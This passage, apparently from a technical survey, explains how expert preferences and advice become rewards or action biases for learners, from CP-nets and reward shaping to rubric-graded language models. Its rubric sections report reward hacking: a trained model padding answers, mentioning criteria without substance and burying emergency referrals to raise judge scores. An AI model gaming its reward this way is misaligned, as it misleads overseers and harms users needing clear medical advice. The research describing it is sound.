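One response is to assign numbers and make sure that they never contradict the expert. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2013), in *UCP-Networks*, add a table of numbers to each variable of a CP-net. The utility of an outcome is the sum of the entries that apply to it:

u(outcome) = Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ, parents of xᵢ)

Suppose that for a sleeping patient a quiet delivery contributes 0.3 and a fast one 0, that for a waking patient a fast delivery contributes 0.2 and a quiet one 0, and that sleep itself contributes s. If a patient wakes during a fast delivery, the total loses s but gains 0.2, because fast delivery is now preferred. The total is therefore consistent with the statement that asleep is better than awake only if s is greater than 0.2. In general, a change for the worse in a parent must lower the total by at least as much as its children could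 add in response. A quicker test requires the smallest gap in the parent's table to be at least the sum of the largest gaps in its children's tables. Here s would have to be at least 0.3, which is sufficient but stricter than necessary.

With such numbers, comparing two outcomes takes two sums. Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues (2009) point out in *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* that building the tables can take time exponential in the number of variables connected to each node. They describe a similar drawback in McGeachie and Doyle's method, which derives a numerical value function from the graph of all the rankings that a set of statements implies.

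These methods preserve the expert's order of outcomes, but not necessarily the sizes of the gaps between them. An automatic construction might value a fast delivery at 0.7 or at 0.9, and the robot would then choose its route based on a preference nobody has expressed. *UCP-Networks* therefore includes a procedure for asking questions. Each answer narrows the possible weights, and the questions can stop once one option is good enough under all the weights that remain. On the ward, it is enough to ask whether a fast delivery is worth more or less than 0.8.

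If nobody is there to answer, the robot can plan with the partial order itself. It discards any policy that does worse than some other policy under every set of values the statements allow. It would discard a fast route that also failed one time in five, since the reliable fast route always beats it. The quiet route and the reliable fast route would both remain. To choose between them, the robot could compare how much it might lose with each. With the quiet route it would lose at most 0.2, if a fast delivery turns out to be worth almost as much as a quiet one. With the fast route it could lose nearly 0.8. A cautious robot would therefore take the quiet route until someone told it more. In larger problems, too many policies can remain for this to help much.

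### Strict priorities and the win ratio

An expert may be able to rank the variables themselves. If delivering the parcel always matters more than how it is delivered, the robot can first minimize the chance of failure and consider quietness only to break ties. It then takes the fast route, and would do so even if the quiet route failed only once in a million deliveries. Few people who say one thing matters more than another mean it that strictly.

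Physicians use strict priorities to compare treatment results. In heart-failure trials, statisticians often use the *win ratio*, which Parnas, Even and colleagues (2026) describe in *Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy Learning* as a leading approach of the past decade. The statisticians pair treated patients with untreated ones and compare deaths first. They compare strokes only if both patients survived, and hospital stays only if neither had a stroke. The preference for avoiding a stroke is thus conditional on survival. The ratio is the number of pairs in which the treated patient did better divided by the number in which the untreated patient did.

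Parnas and colleagues turn this comparison into a rule for choosing treatments for individual patients. For a patient with features x, their simplest method finds the k most similar treated patients and the k most similar untreated ones and compares all k² pairs. A win for the treatment counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. The average estimates

E[ w(Y₁, Y₀) ]

where w is the score, and Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes of a treated and an untreated patient who both have features x. The rule recommends treatment if this average is higher than the average with the roles reversed.

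The pairs have to consist of different people, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. This limits what the data can show, even in a randomized trial. Suppose outcomes run from 1 to 6, with 6 the best, and three treated patients score 2, 4 and 6 while three similar untreated patients score 1, 3 and 5. The treatment may have improved everyone by one point, or it may have raised one person from 1 to 6 and lowered the other two from 3 to 2 and from 5 to 4. The data are identical in both cases. Across all nine possible pairs, the treated patient scores higher in two thirds. This win rate is a usable summary, but it is not the share of patients the treatment helped.

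Parnas and colleagues tested the method with ranked outcomes on student records from a Tennessee experiment on class size. They ranked outcomes first by whether the student dropped out of the study, which stood in for death, and then by math score. A neural network trained on the records generated the outcomes, so the researchers knew the correct policy. Policies learned from ranked comparisons did better than those learned from averages. When they made each student's two possible outcomes strongly correlated, their estimates of how good a policy was became less accurate, but the policies hardly got worse. The researchers did not test the method on patients.

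A strict ranking decides which outcome settles each pair, but the win rate gives every win the same weight. Suppose a treatment loses 5% of pairs because the treated patient died, wins 10% because the treated patient stayed out of the hospital, and ties the rest. It wins twice as often as it loses, so choosing by win rate favors it despite the extra deaths. In the ward example, if delivery comes first and manner second, a quiet trip to a sleeping patient beats a fast one in 80% of pairs, and the robot takes the quiet route even if a fast delivery is worth 0.99. The robot took the fast route when it used the same ranking but minimized failures first.

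### Fitting a reward to people's choices

Patients differ in how they trade one outcome against another, and their answers can reveal the difference. Zitovsky, Wilson and Kosorok (2023), in *A Flexible Framework for Incorporating Patient Preferences Into Q-Learning*, designed a method around a trial of treatments for chronic low back pain. Patients answer 12 questions that ask them to choose between sets of outcomes, rank the outcomes and rate their satisfaction. From these answers the method estimates a weight for each of three outcomes, namely pain, fatigue and cognition, and the trial data show how each treatment affects them. At the last treatment decision, the Q-value is

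Q(history, treatment) = Σⱼ E[weight j | history] × E[outcome j | history, treatment]

Two patients with the same symptoms can get different recommendations if one minds fatigue more. The method performed well on simulated patients, but it assumes that a patient's preference weights have no further effect on the outcomes once the history is known.

A more general approach is to learn the reward from pairwise choices. The *Bradley-Terry model* assumes that a person who compares outcomes A and B chooses A with probability

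P(A ≻ B) = exp r(A) / [ exp r(A) + exp r(B) ]

where r is the reward. The likelihood of a set of choices is the product of these probabilities, one for each choice, and training adjusts r to make it as large as possible. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), this is the same as minimizing

− Σ log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Meta's researchers used a ranking loss of this kind in *Llama 2* (2023) to train models that score a chatbot's answers. They trained separate models for helpfulness and safety because a single model can perform poorly when the two conflict.

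Suppose that 95% of nurses choose a quiet delivery to a sleeping patient over a failed one, and 90% choose a fast delivery over a failed one. With failure at 0, a quiet delivery is worth ln(95/5) = 2.94 and a fast one ln(90/10) = 2.20. The quiet route's average value is 0.8 × 2.94 = 2.36, so it is the better choice. If only 93% had chosen quiet over failure, a quiet delivery would be worth 2.59, its route would average 2.07, and the fast route would be better. Both results are consistent with the expert's statement that quiet is better than fast, yet a difference of two percentage points changes the decision. The model also estimates the size of each gap from how often people disagree, so if every nurse gave the same answer, the best-fitting gap would be infinite.

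The program can treat an expert's statement as a constraint on the fit. It then minimizes the loss above only over rewards in which r(asleep, quiet, y) is greater than r(asleep, fast, y) for every y. The statement fixes which reward is larger, even where the nurses' answers are few or noisy, and the answers determine how much larger it is.

At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, did something close to this for a chatbot. Their rules contain conditional preferences. Refusing is better than complying if a request is dangerous, and worse if it is harmless. They broke the rules into simple propositions, such as "the answer contains a short apology", and had a language model estimate the probability φᵢ that each one was true of an answer. The total reward is

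R(total) = R(learned from human comparisons) + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ

They fitted the weights wᵢ so that the total ranked sample answers as the rules required. The resulting chatbot scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety judgments. The method depends on a capable grader. The largest model they tried as a grader judged about 94% of the propositions correctly, and the smallest only 44%.

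### Rubrics as rewards

Developers can train a language model on documents that state its intended values, or they can use written criteria to grade its answers. A *rubric* is a checklist for this purpose, with items such as "tells the user to call emergency services". A second language model, the judge, decides which items an answer satisfies, and the model in training usually receives the weighted sum as its reward:

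R = Σ wᵢ sᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight. The sum treats every criterion as unconditional, although a physician's preferences often aren't. A reminder to drink fluids does little good in an answer that doesn't tell a parent to take a sick baby to the hospital.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows what this can lead to. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on medical questions with rubrics, and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. A language model judged its answers on two scores. *Coverage* is the score on detailed criteria for each question, similar to those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text.

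| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a tighter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups rewritten, with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model's answers were four times as long as the original model's. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model produced almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. In another answer, it didn't advise calling 911 until after 2,165 characters. Two judges who saw no rubric also preferred the original model's answers, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%.

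To find out what the reward encouraged, the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 cases and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward. A model can therefore get a higher reward by mentioning many things than by getting the main decision right, which is harder.

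Answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate, so length was not the main cause. Changing the weights didn't help either, and a penalty for drifting from the original model helped only when it was strong enough to stop the learning. Changing how the criteria combine did help. Suppose a clear referral and a reminder to drink fluids have equal weight, and the model gets the referral right in 20% of its answers. If their scores are added, a reminder earns as much as a correct referral. If the two count only together, adding a reminder earns credit only in the 20% of answers with a correct referral, while correcting the referral earns full credit in any answer that has the reminder. Correcting the referral in those answers therefore earns five times as much, on average, as adding reminders. ProRubric, the researchers' own method, also gives each group of criteria a *failure clause*,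 a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

ProRubric recovered only 38% of the lost appropriateness. It still adds up the groups' scores, so extra material still raises the reward, and its answers were about three times as long as the original model's. With a model twice the size, ProRubric reached 45.8, against 29.5 for the weighted sum. Training the small model to imitate sample answers from the same source as the rubrics gave an appropriateness of 66.3, higher than any reward-based method, but lowered scores on medical and science exams. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in creative and other writing.

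In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had found a similar reversal and explained it differently. They first separated out the judge's mistakes. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Typical mistakes were accepting half of a two-part requirement and treating an implied point as stated. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, but the trained model still got worse in other ways. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of medical prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics leave too much out, since 90.2% of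 their weight rewards the presence of something and very little penalizes errors or padding.

Both explanations can be true. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, regrouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, so the weighted sum causes part of the harm. Most of the loss remained however the criteria were combined, so some of it may come from faults that no criterion mentions. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) likewise describes models that pad their answers to satisfy criteria about completeness.

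Other researchers have tried to make the checklist harder to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training program leaves out random criteria at each step, so the model can't tune its answers to a fixed list. The method in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) is closer to a CP-net. It builds a graph of the criteria for each question and reduces the credit for a criterion when its prerequisites probably aren't met. Unlike a CP-net, the graph is used to compute a numerical reward, so someone has to choose the weights as well as the arrows.

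## Turning advice into extra reward or a bias on actions

Often a learner already has a reward for its task, and the expert's statement only needs to help it earn that reward sooner, rather than replace the reward as a rubric does. A programmer can give the learner extra reward when it does what the expert recommends, which researchers call *reward shaping*. Alternatively, the programmer can leave the reward unchanged and make the learner more likely to choose the recommended action.

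### A bonus that the learner can collect forever

The ward robot stands three steps from a patient's bed. It earns 1 for delivering the parcel, which ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The expert says that the robot should move toward the bed, so a programmer adds a bonus of 1 for every step that brings it closer. A robot that goes straight to the bed collects three bonuses and the delivery reward, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52. A robot that alternates forever between stepping forward and stepping back collects a bonus on every second move, for a total of 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … ≈ 5.26, so the best policy under the new reward never delivers the parcel.

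Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. The extra reward looked reasonable, but the program learned to ride in a loop and collect it repeatedly (recounted in Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020, *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*).

### Potential-based shaping

The bonus fails because the robot gains by stepping forward and loses nothing by stepping back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed a form of shaping that charges for the step back. The programmer gives every state a *potential* Φ(s), a number for how promising the state is. For moving from s to s′ the learner receives the extra reward

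F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential is minus the number of steps left, the robot's first step forward earns 0.9 × (−2) − (−3) = 1.2, and stepping back again costs it 0.7. The total discounted rewards are then:

| Behavior | No shaping | Bonus of 1 per step closer | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the bed | 0.81 | 3.52 | 3.81 |
| Steps back and forth forever | 0 | 5.26 | 3.00 |

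Potential-based shaping adds exactly 3 to both behaviors, so delivering the parcel is still better by 0.81. The same holds for any other behavior. Along a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the total extra reward is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next. What is left at the far end shrinks to zero, because γ is less than 1 and the potentials have a fixed limit. Every policy that starts in s₀ therefore gains the same amount, and whichever policy was best before is still best. The best Q-values change to

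Q(shaped)(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Subtracting the same number from every action in a state doesn't change which action has the highest value.

If an episode ends after a limited number of steps, the last term doesn't vanish by itself. According to Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual remedy is to set the potential to zero in every final state. If a dead battery also ended the episode and had a potential of 5, the robot could earn extra reward by running its battery down. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of bonus for moving between states is sure to preserve the best policy.

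The proof guarantees that shaping is safe, but not that it speeds up learning. Bahrpeyma explains that for a learner that keeps its Q-values in a table and usually takes the action with the highest value, shaping leads to the same behavior as starting the table at Φ(s) instead of zero. Shaping therefore helps to the extent that the expert's potentials are a good first guess at the true values. Large neural networks may benefit less. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains in learning speed, although potential-based terms were easier to tune than ordinary bonuses because their exact size mattered less. Bahrpeyma also cites a 2025 experiment in which Müller and Kudenko measurably improved learning in deep networks by adding the same constant to every potential, a change that in theory makes no difference.

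### Potentials for actions

A potential assigns values to states, but advice such as "take the quiet route when the floor is wet" recommends an action. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the method to state-action pairs in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003). The extra reward becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. Because the potential now differs between actions, the learner has to add Φ(s, a) back to its Q-values before comparing them.

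Translating advice directly into such a potential can backfire. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) give the example of an expert who sets the potential of the recommended state-action pair to 1 and all others to 0. Ignoring discounting, a learner that takes the recommended action receives an extra reward of 0 − 1 = −1. To avoid this, the expert would also have to set potentials for the pairs that follow, which requires knowing how the environment responds.

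Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted experts to be able to write any bonus they liked, so they had the program work out the potential. Let R† be the expert's bonus, for example 1 for taking the quiet route on a wet floor. While the program learns its Q-values, it also learns a second value function Φ, using −R† as the reward. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′), and therefore γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a)

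The potential-based reward now equals the expert's bonus on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that because Φ started at zero, the learner had nothing to add back and would still find the best policy. They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the far corner and a bonus for every move right or down. A learner that received the plain bonus found a loop and got worse over 100 episodes. With the new method, the same bonus made learning much faster than without advice.

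Five years later Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed that the argument was wrong. The term left after cancellation is Φₜ, the potential at the moment of choice, which can be nonzero, rather than the initial potential Φ₀, which is zero for every action. More simply, if the extra reward equals the bonus on average, the learner is maximizing the task reward plus the bonus, so a bad bonus can change its best policy. On a 2 × 2 grid where the expert rewarded steps away from the goal, the learner never settled on the shortest route, even when it explored more. Adding Φₜ back fixed this, but then good advice slowed learning. With good advice, Φ grows more negative over time, so the correction takes away more than the earlier shaping had added.

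Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed a simpler method, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES). It doesn't touch the reward. It learns Φ separately and uses it only to choose actions, taking the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ (xi) falls from 1 to 0 over a fixed number of episodes. The Q-values reflect only the real reward, so once ξ is zero the learner can find the best policy whatever the expert said. In tests, PIES learned faster with good advice and recovered from bad advice. However, the tests used a schedule tuned to the quality of the advice. On the small grid, the weight reached zero after about 5 episodes for the bad expert and 50 for the good one, but someone using PIES in practice wouldn't know which kind of expert they had. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*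 (2023) argues that a fixed schedule can waste trials on bad advice and give good advice too little time. It treats the choice between the expert's advice and the learner's own values as a bandit problem, using results to learn which to follow.

### Policy shaping

A weight like ξ has no meaning outside the program, which makes it hard to set. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, replaced it with the probability that the teacher is right. In their method, a teacher watches the learner and sometimes labels its last action "right" or "wrong". Let C be the probability that a label is correct, and Δ the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. Judging by its own labels alone, the action is the best one with probability

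C^Δ / [ C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ ]

If a nurse who is right 80% of the time has approved the quiet route twice, the probability that the route is right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94%, or odds of 16 to 1. Each "right" multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each "wrong" divides them by 4.

The program multiplies this policy from feedback, π_F, by the policy it has learned from its own trials, π_R, and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1:

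π ∝ π_R × π_F

If the robot's own trials give the quiet route a probability of 30%, the quiet route scores 0.3 × 16 = 4.8 and the fast route 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The robot then takes the quiet route with probability 4.8/5.5, or about 87%. The 30% also reflects how confident the learner is that the quiet route is better. To calculate it, the learner keeps a range of plausible numbers for each Q-value, draws from these ranges many times and counts how often each action has the highest value. As trials accumulate, the ranges narrow and each action's share of the draws moves toward 0% or 100%.

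Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping with a simulated teacher on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They measured the reward collected over 300 episodes on a scale where 0 is the score of a learner without a teacher and 1 is the highest possible score. When the teacher labeled every action correctly, policy shaping scored 0.77 on Pac-Man and 0.45 on Frogger, while turning the labels into extra reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the teacher labeled half the actions and was right 80% of the time, policy shaping was best on Frogger, but adding a bonus directly to the Q-values when choosing an action worked better on Pac-Man, scoring 0.25 against 0.13. When labels were right only 55% of the time, policy shaping did about as well as having no teacher, while a method that sometimes chooses actions using only the teacher's feedback scored −2.87 on Pac-Man.

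The comparison favored policy shaping because the researchers gave the program the true value of C but tuned the other methods for a perfect teacher. The teacher's errors were also random, whereas a real nurse who misunderstands the task will make the same mistake every time. The formula counts each repetition as new evidence, so ten mistaken approvals of an action give odds of more than a million to one that the action is right.

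### Asking the expert within a budget

An expert's time is limited, and much of her advice may concern situations the learner already handles well. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) presents RAEL, a program that requests advice in the situations where its policy is least certain. RAEL describes each situation as a list of facts and estimates Q-values with decision trees that branch on those facts. In video games, separate software identifies the objects on the screen and turns them into facts such as "the player is left of a ladder".

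After each round of training, RAEL plays test games and calculates the *entropy* of its policy in every state it visits:

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

Entropy is zero if the policy always picks the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. RAEL shows the expert the state with the highest entropy and deducts one question from its budget. Entropy doesn't measure whether an action is correct, so a learner that is confident in a wrong action will not ask about it.

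The expert answers with a preferred action and can add the facts that justify it. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the state might include two visible divers, the submarine's direction and a low oxygen supply. If the expert recommends moving up and selects only the low oxygen as the reason, RAEL stores the rule "if oxygen is low, move up" and applies it wherever oxygen is low. If she gave only the action, RAEL would apply the advice only in states where all the listed facts were the same.

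At each step, RAEL draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the exploration rate ε, it acts at random. Otherwise, if a rule applies and the number is below ρ (rho), it follows the rule. In all other cases, it takes the action with the highest Q-value. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.8, when a rule applies, it would act at random 10% of the time, follow the rule 70% of the time and take the action with the highest Q-value the remaining 20%. Both ε and ρ can shrink during training.

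RAEL also changes the Q-values. Whenever it takes the advised action, it makes the usual Bellman update and then raises the result, if necessary, until it exceeds the value of every other action by a margin δ (delta):

Q(s, advised) ← max{ Q(s, advised), max Q(s, other) + δ }

If moving up has a value of 2, the best alternative has a value of 3, and δ is 0.1, the value of moving up rises to 3.1.

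Golivand and colleagues allowed three questions in Kangaroo, a game in which a kangaroo climbs ladders to reach its baby, and five in Seaquest. They compared RAEL with a neural network that learns from the screen image (PPO), with NUDGE, which learns a policy made of logical rules, and with BlendRL, which combines rules and a network. The average rewards after 300,000 training steps were:

| Learner | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
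|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 0 |
| BlendRL | 0 | 0 |
| NUDGE | 0 | 20.2 |
| RAEL, expert gives actions only | 51 | 40 |
| RAEL, expert gives actions and conditions | 55 | 110 |

In Seaquest, stating the condition as well as the action nearly tripled the reward. The zeros show only that the other methods start slowly, since methods that rely on neural networks typically need millions of steps. The learning curves show that RAEL earned more with advice than without it in both games, whereas the table doesn't separate the effect of the advice from that of learning with facts and trees. Five questions also helped in Blocks World, a task of stacking blocks into one tower. The video games were simplified, with no falling coconuts in Kangaroo and no missiles in Seaquest.

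The researchers also had GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, write rules for playing well, and measured the share of these rules that each learned policy followed. In Kangaroo with an enemy monkey, the share was 25% without advice, 75% when the advice gave only actions, and 100% when it also gave conditions. In Seaquest, the shares were 21%, 44% and 75%. If the expert's advice resembled GPT-5's rules, part of this rise shows only that the learner followed the advice.

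In an earlier attempt, Golivand and colleagues used a version of Kangaroo without threats, where the learner did well on its own. They gave it the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" in advance and raised the Q-value of going up. The kangaroo began to climb down ladders so it could climb them again. Bellman updates pass an inflated value on to neighboring states, so the raised Q-value worked like the bonus for stepping toward the bed. Golivand and colleagues concluded that advice should come on demand, but RAEL's margin raises Q-values too, so giving advice on demand doesn't remove the risk by itself.

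### Advice with stated uncertainty

RAEL treats every answer as equally reliable. Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, let the strength of advice depend on how sure the advisor is. They use *subjective logic*, which splits an opinion into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, with b + d + u = 1. A fourth number, the base rate a, is the probability to assume in the absence of evidence. The opinion corresponds to the probability

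P = b + a · u

An advisor who knows nothing has u = 1, and P is then just the base rate.

As in their earlier study, the learner crosses a frozen lake, here a grid with holes. The advisor rates cells from −2 to +2, and the program divides 1 − u between belief and disbelief according to the rating. A rating of +2 with u = 0.5 gives b = 0.5 and d = 0. The program then combines this opinion with the probability of each action that leads to the cell. Because the learner's starting policy has no uncertainty attached, their formulas amount to multiplying the odds of the action by

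(b + u) / (d + u)

Here that is 1/0.5 = 2. If one of four actions starts at 25%, its odds are 1 to 3. Doubling them gives 2 to 3, or 40%, and rescaling the four probabilities to add up to 1 lowers this to 35%. The program does this once, before training starts, and the learner then continues by trial alone.

The grid had 12 × 12 cells, a fifth of them holes, and a reward of 1 at the goal. The table gives the average reward over 10,000 episodes. A learner without advice collected 698.

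| Uncertainty u | Program rates all cells | Program rates holes and goal | Person rates 10% of cells | Person rates 5% of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

Confident ratings of about seven cells, 5% of the grid, raised the reward more than elevenfold. At u = 0.6 and above, the learner with advice no longer differed significantly from the learner without it. The person was one of the researchers and, like the program, had full information about the lake. The experiment therefore measures how much a learner loses by doubting good advice, but it doesn't test whether stated uncertainty protects the learner from bad advice.

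### What remains after long training

If the ward lays non-slip flooring, the advice to take the quiet route on a wet floor becomes wrong. Whether the robot finds out depends on where the advice is stored:

| Method | What remains of the advice | Can trials overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bonus | The bonus | Not if the bonus outweighs the real reward |
| Potential-based shaping | An offset shared by all actions in a state | Yes |
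| PIES | Nothing, once ξ is zero | Yes |
| Policy shaping | The count of labels | Yes, unless the teacher keeps repeating the mistake |
| RAEL | The rule and the margin | Doubtful |
| Subjective logic | Only its effect on the starting policy | Yes, unless the advisor ruled an action out with no uncertainty |

With policy shaping, the nurse's two approvals still count 16 to 1 in favor of the quiet route. If the robot's own trials lower the probability that this route is best to 1%, the combined probability is 14%, and it keeps falling with further trials. Collecting these trials takes a while because the robot seldom takes the fast route at first. In the subjective-logic method, a rating of −2 with u = 0 multiplies the odds by zero. The robot then never tries the action, so it can't discover that the advisor was wrong.

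Golivand and colleagues describe RAEL's advice as a soft constraint that the learner can overrule. This is true of the choice of action, since ρ can decay to zero, but their formula for the margin contains no decay. Each time the robot took the quiet route on a wet floor, the update would raise that route's Q-value back above the fast route's, however well the fast route had done. The final policy takes the action with the highest Q-value, so it would probably keep following the outdated rule. To make the advice temporary, a programmer would have to switch off the margin as well.

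Advice that fades can also disappear too early. PIES lowers the advice's weight after every episode, even if the learner has not yet met the situation the advice concerns. If the floor is never wet during those episodes, the robot will have neither advice nor experience when it first encounters a wet floor, whereas a stored rule like RAEL's would still apply.

Strict advice can stop a neural network from learning in the states it covers. In *The Actor-Advisor*, Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2019) multiply a network's action probabilities by the advisor's, as in policy shaping, and train the network on the product. If the advisor allows only one action in a state, the product is the same whatever the network outputs, so training on that state doesn't change the weights. The researchers consider this useful for safety rules, because such a rule doesn't disturb what the network learns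 in other states. But if someone later removes the rule, the network has had no practice at choosing actions in the states it covered. With softer advice, the network can learn to ignore a bad recommendation.

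## Treating expert statements as evidence to be weighed

Bonuses, stored rules and fading weights all keep advice separate from what the learner knows about the world, so a programmer must decide in advance how long the advice should last. A learner can instead treat a statement as evidence, just as it treats a slip on a wet floor. It then uses both statements and trials to update a single set of beliefs about how the world works, and chooses its actions based on those beliefs.

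The factor of 4 for the ward expert's claim about wet floors was an assumption. To use ordinary sentences as evidence, a learner must be able to estimate such a factor for anything a person might say. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) obtained these factors from a language model and compared the resulting program with people learning the same video games.

### One formula for words and trials

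The program's beliefs follow Bayes' rule with two kinds of evidence:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

T is a theory, a complete set of rules for a game. E is the program's experience of playing, L is a message from an earlier player, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula assumes that the message and the experience are independent given the rules.

In the ten games, players move a dark blue square around a grid of other colored squares, and nobody tells them the rules or how to win. Each theory is a short program, written in a language for describing video games, that specifies how each color moves, what happens when two colors touch, and what wins or loses the game. The prior P(T) favors simple theories. It assigns a 25% chance that any two colors affect each other and a 10% chance that the death of any color counts toward a win or a loss.

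Because a theory is a program, the computer can run it. To calculate P(E | T), it starts from a recorded situation and simulates the action it took there 20 times under the rules of T. If the yellow square moved left in the recording, and it moves left in 5 of the 20 simulations, that event has a probability of 25% under T. The computer then multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded events.

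To estimate P(L | T), the program gives Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model that Meta released in 2024, a description of T and instructions to write advice for a future player. It then calculates the probability that the model would write exactly L. This probability is tiny for any particular message, but only the ratio between theories matters. "Avoid yellow at all cost!" is more likely after a description in which yellow kills the player than after one in which it doesn't.

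This way of interpreting language comes from the Rational Speech Act framework, in which a listener considers how likely the speaker would have been to say the same thing in each possible state of the world (*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, 2021). What the speaker leaves out is therefore also evidence. A player who knew that yellow kills would probably mention it, so a long message that never mentions yellow suggests that yellow is harmless. Colas and colleagues told the language model to mention every important interaction, which people often fail to do, so their program may have read too much into people's omissions. Language models also imitate human speakers imperfectly. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025), which studied how people exaggerate prices, found signs that language models are worse at predicting what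 people would say than at judging which prices are likely.

### Searching with twenty theories

A game with only five kinds of object has more than 10²⁰ possible theories, far too many to score. The program therefore uses a *particle filter*, which keeps 20 candidate theories and improves them as evidence comes in. It copies probable candidates and drops improbable ones. It also changes one rule at a time, and replaces theory T with the altered theory T′ with probability

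min( 1, P(T′ | E, L) / P(T | E, L) )

A more probable theory always replaces the old one, and a theory that is a third as probable replaces it one time in three. Accepting some less probable theories lets the search leave a theory that no single change would improve. The program searches a little every 20 steps of play, and much more when a new kind of object appears or when it loses a life.

Random changes would rarely find the right rule, so the language model also helps propose changes. It reads the message and answers multiple-choice questions, such as what happens to dark blue when it touches yellow. The program gives these answers and its general-purpose proposals equal weight. The message therefore affects both which rules the program tries and how it scores them. The standard acceptance formula corrects for the first effect, but the version Colas and colleagues give does not, so a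 message can count for somewhat more than Bayes' rule allows.

To choose actions, the program simulates the game under its most probable theory. It lists the collisions it could bring about and gives each a value, for example 10 points if the collision helps to win and 6 if it creates a useful tool. It then adds an exploration value, which measures how much the 20 candidates disagree:

exploration value = 1 − share of candidates that make the most common prediction

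If 15 candidates predict that touching yellow is fatal and 5 predict that nothing happens, touching yellow has an exploration value of 0.25. The program picks a collision, with higher-valued ones more likely to be chosen, and searches for a ten-action sequence that leads to it. In these simulated plans, winning adds 100 points and losing subtracts 100.

### How much the messages helped

Colas and colleagues had 120 people play five games each, with 15 lives to complete the four levels of each game. A third played without advice, a third read one message per game from an earlier human player, and a third read one message per game from the program. The people who wrote messages earned a bonus if their readers did well. The program played every game 20 times in each condition and read the same messages.

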